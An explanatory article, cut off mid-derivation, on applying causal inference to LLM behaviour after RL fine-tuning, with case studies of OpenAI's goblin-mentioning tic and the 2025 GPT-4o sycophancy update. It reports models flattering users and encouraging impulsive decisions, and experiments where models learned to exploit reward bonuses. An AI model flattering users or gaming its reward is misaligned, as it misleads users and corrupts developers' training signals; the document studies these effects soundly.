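# Using causal inference to explain the behaviour of large language models after reinforcement learning fine-tuning

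## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning and the basic ideas of causal inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text. A developer samples outputs from the model, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to improve models at mathematics and programming, and to make them give answers that readers prefer. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that distinguishes the effects of a change from what merely accompanies it. Researchers developed much of it in medicine and economics, where they often cannot run the experiments they want.

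Suppose a model flatters its users after RL fine-tuning. The reward may be responsible, but so may pretraining or any training stage in between, and the amount of flattery measured depends on the prompts and the method of counting. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that such questions arise throughout language model development, from choosing pretraining data to safety audits. Developers want to know what would have happened under a different choice, but often have only logs from systems where those choices were not made at random. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, but the vocabulary it borrows from statistics fits RL fine-tuning well.

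### From raw text to RL

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then further training to extend the model to long documents.

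Post-training starts from there. Olmo 3's reasoning model first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an output is correct. For the 32-billion-parameter version, everything up to the end of the long-document stage took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

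The boundaries between these stages are not clean. The Olmo team included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so a behaviour that appears during RL may originate much earlier. The order of the stages also varies. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a pretrained model, without SFT. For DeepSeek-R1, it used an RL stage, then SFT on the resulting model's best outputs, then more RL. The reward used in the first RL stage can thus influence the final model through the SFT data. "Base model" therefore has to mean the model immediately before whichever stage is under study.

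### One update

A widely used RL algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One update runs as follows. The current model produces a group of answers to the same question; DeepSeek used 64. Each answer receives a score, either from a checking program or from a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between responses to predict which one people prefer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

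A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

The result is called the answer's advantage, and it applies to every token in that answer. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that comparing answers with one another removes the need for a separate network to estimate how good an answer should be.

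Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the reward does not change the model. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so when a correct solution happens to open with a compliment to the user, training makes both the compliment and the solution more likely. Over many groups of answers, these effects on compliments tend to cancel, unless compliments and correct answers occur together more often than they would by chance.

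### What the reward and the base model each contribute

Many RL methods add a KL anchor, a penalty that keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood when RL began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The training then aims at the highest average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the anchor. This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an output y,

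π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for the output, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

In words, the ideal trained model is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the same formula as a generalised form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward in the place of evidence. The result depends strongly on β. For example, if an output has a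 probability of 1% under the reference model and a reward of 1, while all other outputs have a reward of 0, its probability rises to about 7% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99% with β = 0.1. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Actual training only approximates this optimum, and some developers weaken or drop the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. Even without the penalty, the outcome depends on the starting model, because a model can learn only from answers it produces.

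Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a toy task to measure how a reward's effect depends on the starting model. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation word for word. Qwen2-7B went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5% to only 10%. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so comparisons within Qwen3-1.7B are more informative. When the researchers first used SFT to raise its starting rate to 14%, the same reward brought it to 98.7%. RL left the rate at zero if they had first trained the model not to produce the quotation. The reward thus added about 85 percentage points, 10 points or nothing, depending on the model's prior behaviour. A different reward, which gave partial credit for near matches, brought the unmodified model to 48.8%.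 The effect of a reward signal is therefore defined only for a given base model and scoring method.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make such statements precise with potential outcomes. The treatment, A, is what someone changes, and the outcome, Y, is the behaviour of interest. Y(a) is the outcome that would occur if the treatment took the value a. If A = 1 means training with a given reward signal and A = 0 means the same training without it, the effect on one unit is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect over many units is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means "the average of". However, we can observe only one of the two outcomes for any one unit, just as a patient either took a drug or did not.

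Causal effects are in one way easier to study in language models than in patients, because a researcher can copy a checkpoint and train one copy with the reward and the other without it. In *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, Wankmüller (2022) notes that, for training pipelines in general, running a pipeline with method A today does not alter what it would yield with method B tomorrow. She criticizes researchers for comparing a handful of finished models and then writing as though they had compared methods. Showing that one method beats another in general requires an average over many pipelines, drawn from a population that the researcher has defined.

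A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to what the researcher believes it affects. The arrows add information that is not in the data. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, notes that reversing an arrow between two variables can leave all their joint probabilities the same, and that many different processes can generate the same statistical relation between them. In his example, pushing a book harder moves it further across a desk, but a table of forces and positions would not show that the push causes the movement rather than the reverse.

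Frauen and colleagues illustrate confounding, the most familiar problem in causal inference, with a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If the router sends hard queries to the larger model, that model can look worse than the smaller one in the logs. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (which model answers) and the outcome (how good the answer is).

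An effect modifier changes the size of the treatment's effect, but it doesn't have to influence which models receive the treatment. The base model was an effect modifier in the quotation experiment. The same feature can be both an effect modifier and a confounder, depending on how the comparison was made. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models readily answer questions even without a special prompt format, and suggested that this may partly explain why most attempts to repeat R1-Zero used them. Comparing those RL-trained models with other companies' models is confounded, because the base model influenced both the decision to apply this kind of RL and the result. If both arms of an experiment start from the same checkpoint, the base model can't confound the comparison, but it still modifies the effect, so the result may not hold for another model family.

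A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome. For instance, RL may lengthen a model's written reasoning, which may in turn raise its accuracy. If so, a researcher who compares only answers of equal length to make the comparison fairer removes part of the effect under study.

Many treatments are also compound, meaning that they combine several changes. The last RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning, and widened the range of tasks. Comparing the model before and after that stage therefore shows only the combined effect of these changes.

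These effects can be recovered only if they are identifiable, meaning that the available evidence and stated assumptions determine a single value for each. Frauen and colleagues describe a language model that is the only judge of answer quality and favours long answers. Without unbiased human ratings for comparison, the effect of a change on real quality is not identifiable. Collecting more of the judge's scores makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

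### Why the training run is the unit

A researcher can sample ten thousand answers from a model in an afternoon. If the prompts are independent, this is enough to estimate that model's rate of flattery to within about one percentage point. It does not show how much the rate would differ if the developer repeated the training with another random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and the sampling of answers during training. Many answers to many prompts are therefore the right evidence about one finished model, but a study of what a reward does gets only one observation from each complete training run.

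*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single training run can mislead. It compared two reward objectives, with three seeds each, on a measure of how strongly behaviour depended on the model's written reasoning. The three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under a reward for accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under a reward for faithful reasoning. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but the accuracy results differed in sign, and the spread between runs exceeded the difference between the two rewards. A study with one run per reward could therefore have found a stronger dependence under either reward, depending on the seeds.

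Some outcomes are more stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds, more than it did with any change to the data or recipe, but the share of reasoning written in Greek was the same in all three. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming tasks with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point for a smaller one. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained three RL runs from one shared SFT checkpoint, and their success rates ranged from 46.8% to 48.8%. This range leaves out any variation that repeating SFT would add. Three runs are also a small sample, and nobody can tell in advance which outcomes will be stable.

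Answers from the same model are not all independent evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all answers to a prompt and its paraphrases into one cluster, because they share the prompt's topic and difficulty. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) likewise warns psychologists against treating a thousand outputs from one model as a thousand participants.

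### A worked example

In an invented example, a model flatters users in 20% of its answers before post-training, 35% after SFT and 50% after RL. A researcher has to state the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before subtracting one rate from another.

| Subtraction | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 35 − 20 | 15 points | What did SFT do to this pretrained model? |
| 50 − 35 | 15 points | What did the whole RL stage add to this SFT checkpoint? |
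| 50 − 20 | 30 points | What did post-training do altogether? |

None of the three isolates a particular reward signal, because the RL stage also brought new prompts, other rewards and many more updates. To find the contribution of, say, a reward model trained on users' ratings, the developer has to repeat the RL stage from the SFT checkpoint with that reward removed and everything else the same. If the repeat ends at 42%, the reward signal accounts for 50 − 42 = 8 points, given the rest of the recipe. That figure still comes from only one run of each kind. With several seeds per arm, the difference between the arms' averages would estimate the effect, and the spread within each arm would show how uncertain the estimate is.

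The effect of RL can depend on whether the model has already been through SFT, so the table does not show that RL caused half of the increase. Suppose the developer also applies RL directly to the pretrained model, skipping SFT, and flattery rises only from 20% to 24%. RL then adds 4 points without SFT and 15 points with it. The 11-point difference arises only when both stages are applied, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

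All of this assumes that both models were measured the same way. A chat template is the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message before the model processes it, sometimes including a standing instruction called the system prompt. Suppose the researcher tests the SFT checkpoint with one template and the RL model with a newer one that asks for a warm tone, and the newer template alone adds 6 points of flattery. The subtraction still gives 15 points, but RL produced only 9 of them. Sampling more answers would not correct this error, but testing both checkpoints under both templates would. It would also show whether RL's effect is larger under one of the templates.

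Six points is a reasonable guess. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), a small edit to the system prompt of a tool-use test raised the score of one untrained model, Qwen3-4B, by at least as much as RL usually does. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) studied four model sizes that came with slightly different templates, and dealt with this problem by giving each base model the same template as its RL-trained counterpart.

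Even when two models receive identical prompts, a comparison can mislead if the scoring favours one model's style. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gave pairs of base and RL-trained models the same questions and scored the stored outputs twice. The RL models had trained on mathematics; the questions were multiple-choice tests of other subjects. With standard scoring programs, several of which look for the answer inside a typeset box, the measured gain in accuracy from RL averaged 22.5 points. With a program that also accepted answers stated in plain text, it was 4.0 points. Pooled over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain under standard scoring came from where the model wrote its answer. The estimate was 77% when independent language models read the outputs. Almost none of the gain was of this kind in a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe,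 so the same correction cannot be applied to every model. In the four smaller pairs, RL did cause the higher scores, but mostly through the mediator of answer format rather than through better knowledge of the subject.

### When nobody can rerun the training

Repeating an RL stage is expensive, and outsiders usually lack the data to do it. Statisticians have several designs for drawing causal conclusions from records alone, each of which relies on an assumption.

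Adjustment compares treated and untreated cases that share the same values of the confounders, and averages those comparisons over a common mix of cases. It needs a record of every important confounder, and both treated and untreated cases at each value. In an invented version of the router, the large model succeeds on 70% of hard queries and 95% of easy ones, and the small model on 60% and 90%. If four-fifths of the large model's queries are hard but only one-fifth of the small model's are, the overall success rates in the logs are 75% for the large model and 84% for the small one. With an even mix of hard and easy queries for both, the rates are 82.5% for the large model and 75% for the small one.

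Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group over the same period. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. This method is especially hard to apply to language models because one set of weights produces all the answers. A reward applied only to English conversations may also change the French conversations used for comparison, which would then have received some of the treatment.

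An instrumental variable affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no common cause with the outcome. Dividing its effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment gives the treatment's effect, at least for the cases whose treatment it changed. For example, if a router switches to a spare model whenever a server happens to fail, the failure could serve as an instrument for which model answered, as long as it does not also cut answers short. Frauen and colleagues point to a proposal by Xia and co-workers to use instruments to address confounding in preference training data.

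### Four places to intervene

Researchers need fewer of these assumptions when they can intervene, and with a language model they can do so in four places. The most direct is the training run, where they can change the reward, the data or the starting checkpoint, train again, and compare the resulting models. Only this kind of experiment directly tests what training does, and it is also the most expensive.

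Intervening on the response given to a reward model takes less compute than a training run. A researcher can add a compliment to an answer, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the score rises. This shows whether the reward model favours compliments, and so whether RL would push the model towards them. Finding out whether that push is strong enough to change the trained model requires a training run.

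Anyone with access to the finished model can test what its answer depends on by changing one word of the question, or one sentence of the model's written reasoning before it continues. The test shows what the answer depends on now, regardless of which training stage produced that dependence.

Finally, a researcher who has the model's weights can intervene on its activations, the numbers the network computes internally to produce each token. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, perhaps a run of the model before RL, and observes how the output changes. If flattery disappears when an activation from the earlier model is substituted, that part of the network matters to the flattery in this setting. It may be only one of several parts that can produce the behaviour, and the researcher cannot tell from the swap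 alone which reward, if any, changed that part.

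## How OpenAI traced its models' talk of goblins to a reward signal

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, attributes this habit to a reward signal used to train one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The evidence comes from logs of user traffic and training, with no retraining experiment, so the strength of each step in the argument depends on what else could have produced the same pattern.

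### The rise after GPT-5.1

OpenAI checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

These counts ruled out the possibility that staff had merely noticed a few memorable answers, but they could not show whether the model had changed or people were asking it different things. If more people had started to play fantasy games with ChatGPT that month, mentions would have risen with no change to the weights. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that raw word counts need a baseline of text written for similar purposes and readers. The blogger andreeabogdanovici complains in *how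 an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals. Without absolute rates, a 175% rise could mean, for example, an increase from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses.

Anyone who checks enough words will find some that have become more common by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because OpenAI and its users saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, after the company had already singled out these words. Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, reported the same phenomenon in its own traffic, so a feature of the ChatGPT app is unlikely to have caused all of it.

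### Where the goblins were

The increase with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. Creature words were especially common among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly.

The two shares are enough to work out how much more often the word appeared under Nerdy. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

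(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses thus mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that Nerdy "drove" two-thirds of all mentions, but the shares only show where the mentions occurred. They don't isolate the effect of the personality's reward, because Nerdy responses also came with a different system prompt, which told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI acknowledges that this prompt partly explained the behaviour. A model that had never received the reward might well mention goblins more often when given such instructions.

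The users also differed, since they were not assigned to Nerdy at random, and people who choose it may talk more about games, folklore or programming. If, hypothetically, their choice of subjects tripled the rate of goblin mentions and the prompt alone multiplied it by 13, the reward would account for only a factor of 2, since 3 × 13 × 2 = 78. Many other combinations would fit the published shares equally well.

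OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the rate among former Nerdy users had fallen to everyone else's, total mentions would have dropped by about 66%. If the model's weights stayed the same, the actual drop measures the effect of the prompt, not of the reward. Retiring Nerdy also offered a way to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the users, because the same people kept using the model with a different prompt. If they still saw more goblin mentions than other users, a likely reason would be what they wrote about or how they wrote.

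### Scores for answers to the same task

OpenAI next examined its training logs with the help of its coding agent, Codex. It compared how the various reward signals had scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that contained neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

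Matching by task removes an important confounder. Some tasks invite talk of goblins. If those tasks were also easier to score well on, outputs that mention creatures would have higher average scores in the pooled logs even if mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward. Comparing outputs within one task holds subject and difficulty constant, and differences between ChatGPT's users no longer affect the comparison.

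The matched outputs can still differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin may also have more jokes, livelier comparisons and a warmer tone, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The matched comparison therefore cannot show that the word itself caused the higher score. A more direct test would be to rewrite an answer without its goblin and score it again. Researchers have used this kind of test to study flattery.

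For the question of whether the reward made goblins more common, this matters less than one might expect, since GRPO reinforces a high-scoring answer as a whole. The formula for the ideal KL-anchored model makes the connection exact. Let p be the share of outputs to a prompt that contain a goblin, and let λ = 1/β be the strength of the reward relative to the anchor. As λ increases, p changes at the rate

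dp/dλ = p(1 − p) × (mean reward with a goblin − mean reward without)

Both means are over the model's own outputs at that value of λ. Goblins become more common whenever the outputs that contain them score higher on average than the rest, even if the reward depends only on the jokes around them. For example, if every goblin output scored 0.07 more than every other output and β were 0.1, goblins that were rare to begin with would become about twice as common.

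The reason for the higher score matters more when a developer tries to fix the problem. Correcting for the word is enough if the reward favours the word itself, but if the reward favours a whimsical style, the model may start mentioning other creatures instead. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, which fits the style explanation better.

The 76.2% figure is also less informative than the size of the score gap would have been, because it only counts the datasets where the gap was positive. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would come up positive about 1.3% of the time. That would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched dozens of reward signals and reported the most extreme, but it is more persuasive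 because the signal that stood out belonged to the personality that the traffic data had already linked to goblins.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment missing from OpenAI's audit. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO and used another language model to score its answers. In some runs, they added 0.5 to the score of any answer that contained certain words. The model learned to exploit this bonus on both datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions.

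On the instruction-following data, the model learned to exploit the bonus on certain words after about 116 training steps, compared with 301 for a bonus on a particular layout and 478 for one on self-praise. In the first 60 steps, the rewarded words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), while the layout and especially the self-praise had appeared less often (0.86 and 0.53). The model probably learned to use the words sooner because the ordinary part of the reward also reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good answers. However, in two of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus, so a score gap in the logs does not guarantee that the model's behaviour will change.

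### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI counted creature words during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. It had applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both sets of samples. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Alternatively, goblins in ordinary answers may have had a source of their own. The parallel rise makes a wholly separate source less likely, since it would have had to act at the same time and in the same proportion. But a single source that affected both sets of samples, such as a general preference reward that favoured creatures, would also be expected to produce a parallel rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected guesses of this sort, including that a few human raters enjoyed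 goblin imagery and training exaggerated their feedback. Repeating the training with only the Nerdy reward switched off would distinguish the two explanations. Both rises should largely disappear if the habit had transferred from Nerdy, and continue if a general reward was responsible.

The parallel rise also means that the 78-to-1 ratio could have come from a reward with no effect or from one with a large effect that raised both rates in the same proportion. Suppose training doubles the rate from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 responses with the prompt, and from 1 to 2 without it. The ratio is 78 to 1 both before and after training, because multiplying both rates by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The ratio then reflects only the prompt, the users and whatever else already differed. OpenAI measured the rise in training samples and the shares in user traffic, so the effect may not cancel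 out exactly.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how easily such a habit spreads, using SFT instead of RL. They trained small models on answers that all mentioned goblins and varied only the system prompt used in training. With the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. The trained model's goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than the average under other prompts. With "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under others.

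The spread of the habit also depended on earlier training, so the result for the Nerdy prompt is weaker evidence against OpenAI's explanation than it first appears. When Zhao and colleagues trained a fresh model under specialised prompts, the goblin rate reached 63.8% under the training prompt and only 0.4% elsewhere. When the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training brought the rates to 72.8% and 68.0%. The earlier stage alone had produced a rate of 46.4% elsewhere, so the specialised training added about 22 points outside its own prompt, compared with almost nothing in the fresh model. The effect of a Nerdy reward might likewise spread further in a model that had already learned to mention goblins sometimes from its general training data. The percentages do not carry over to ChatGPT, because SFT on answers that always contain the word trains the habit much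 more strongly than a reward that occasionally favours it.

### When outputs become training data

OpenAI's models could have picked up their talk of goblins from general training data because developers reuse model outputs. The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some playful outputs mention creatures. Creatures then appear more often in the outputs the model generates during training, some of which go into the data for SFT. A model trained on that data mentions creatures even more readily.

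A standard causal diagram cannot contain a loop, so it has to show each generation of models separately. Arrows run from the reward to one model's outputs, from those outputs to the next model's SFT data, and from that data to the next model's behaviour. The SFT data is a mediator, as it was between DeepSeek-R1's RL stages, so the reward can affect later models trained without that reward.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The Nerdy reward could still explain this increase. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may have affected it directly. It may also have inherited the habit through its SFT data, in which OpenAI found many examples containing the two words. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether that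 number is unusual, because stories and games mention goblins for good reasons, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The loop also makes the explanation harder to refute, since it can account for goblins whether or not a model has the personality. A stricter test would be to train a model with neither the reward nor the affected data. If the explanation is right, that model should mention goblins about as often as models did before GPT-5.1.

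Some outsiders doubted that rewards were involved. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin, and the post suggested that coding personas might sometimes bring out the habit. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a model mentioning them in up to about a quarter of its answers, so this test could easily have missed a habit that was obvious across all of ChatGPT's traffic. Commenters pointed out that programmers have long blamed faults on gremlins. That may explain why creatures turn up in conversations about code, but not why they became more common from one model to the next.

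### Separating the reward from the data

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was too far along for either change, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". This instruction can stop the model from mentioning creatures without changing its weights, so a fair test of the other two measures must be run without it.

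If a later model trained with the reward removed and the data filtered mentions fewer goblins, that will be some evidence that the combination works. But the two measures form a compound treatment, so the result will not show which one was needed (the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users raises a similar problem). A later model will also differ from GPT-5.5 in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would start from one checkpoint and repeat the rest of the training four times, once for each combination of the two measures. The numbers below are invented and give goblin mentions per 10,000 responses without the Nerdy prompt.

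| | Original SFT data | Filtered SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | 40 | 30 |
| Nerdy reward removed | 25 | 2 |

Applying both measures at once shows only their combined effect, a fall from 40 mentions to 2. In this example, filtering alone removes 10 mentions and dropping the reward alone removes 15, but together they remove 38, because either source can sustain much of the habit without the other. The same fall could occur if filtering alone brought the rate down to 2 and dropping the reward had no further effect. The two cases call for different precautions with the next model.

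Filtering by word may also leave some of the cause in place. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes Aden-Ali and colleagues' method for choosing preference data whose small correlations with a concept add up, across many examples, to a large effect on the model. Playful answers that mention no creatures could likewise keep the model inclined to mention goblins. An additional arm with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed would show whether the filter did more than shrink the dataset.

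Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used this kind of control on a small model. The model first saw ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to another made-up word, and a bonus during RL then strengthened the habit of linking them. Retraining without the outputs that had received the bonus reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random outputs made no difference in any seed. Methods that try to identify the responsible outputs from the logs did much worse. Ranking training steps by the size of their update, without reference to the habit, found the steps that mattered about as well as methods designed to trace it.

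Each arm would also need several seeds. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained 60 copies of one small model, each rewarded by its own scores of its answers, and no two ended up with quite the same character. A fixed reward should leave less room for such divergence, but the outcome measured here is style, which may still vary between seeds.

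Even this experiment would measure only what the reward and the data contribute after the shared checkpoint. Any tendency to mention goblins that the checkpoint had learned from earlier rewards would be present in all four arms. To estimate the total effect of the Nerdy reward, OpenAI would have to start from a model that predates the reward and train successive generations with and without it, with each line producing its own SFT data.

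## How preference training can make a model flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, and usually define it more narrowly as agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives what the company calls an early assessment of what went wrong.

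The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

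OpenAI's standard evaluations mostly looked good before the release, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. However, such tests include thumbs ratings, the same kind of data the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on these ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

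### Several changes at once

The update made several changes at once (a compound treatment), so comparing the model before and after it gives only their combined effect. Testing each change separately doesn't solve this problem if the changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are present.

An interaction could have arisen here in several ways. Memory gives a model more of the user's opinions to agree with, which matters more if the reward favours agreement. Even changes with no such connection can interact when the outcome is a percentage. In the ideal KL-anchored model, adding rewards together multiplies their effects on the odds of a behaviour, so their effects in percentage points don't add up. In an invented example, a model starts with 2% sycophantic answers and each of three changes triples the odds. Any one change alone raises the share to about 6%, while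 all three together raise it to about 36%.

| Changes included | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Any one | 5.8% |
| Any two | 15.5% |
| All three | 35.5% |

Each of the three changes alone adds less than 4 points, which a developer might accept or not even notice, but together they add 33.5. The three separate effects sum to only 11 points. Removing any one change from the full set lowers the total by 20 points, and these three drops sum to 60, far more than the actual rise. Neither method correctly divides the rise among the changes, because most of it depends on having more than one change.

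A factorial design trains a model for every combination of changes, so three changes require eight runs. Separating the effects of OpenAI's two remedies for the goblins would take four runs, the smallest factorial design. The main effect of a change is the average outcome in the half of the runs that include it minus the average in the other half, which is 10.8 points in the example. The interaction between two changes is how much adding one alters the effect of the other. In the example, one change has an effect of 3.8 points alone and 9.7 points when a second is present, so their interaction is about 6 points.

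Testing every combination of ten changes would require 1,024 runs, so developers often have to test only a fraction of them. With three changes, they could train three models with one change each and a fourth with all three. But they could not then distinguish the main effect of each change from the interaction between the other two. This makes the smaller design a poor choice if OpenAI is right that the combination of changes caused the problem.

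The thumbs signal would be a compound treatment even in a full factorial design, because adding it introduced a new source of scores and may also have reduced the relative weight of the existing ones. OpenAI's explanation involves both effects. An extra arm could help separate these effects by reducing the weight of the primary signal by the same amount without adding user ratings.

### From a reward gap to more agreement

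Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the scores. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The KL-anchored optimum multiplies each response's probability under the base model by exp(r/β) and rescales. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so their large values correspond to a weak anchor.) The agreement rate after training is therefore E[A·exp(r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)], where both averages are over the base model's responses. Subtracting the original rate, E[A], gives

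change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

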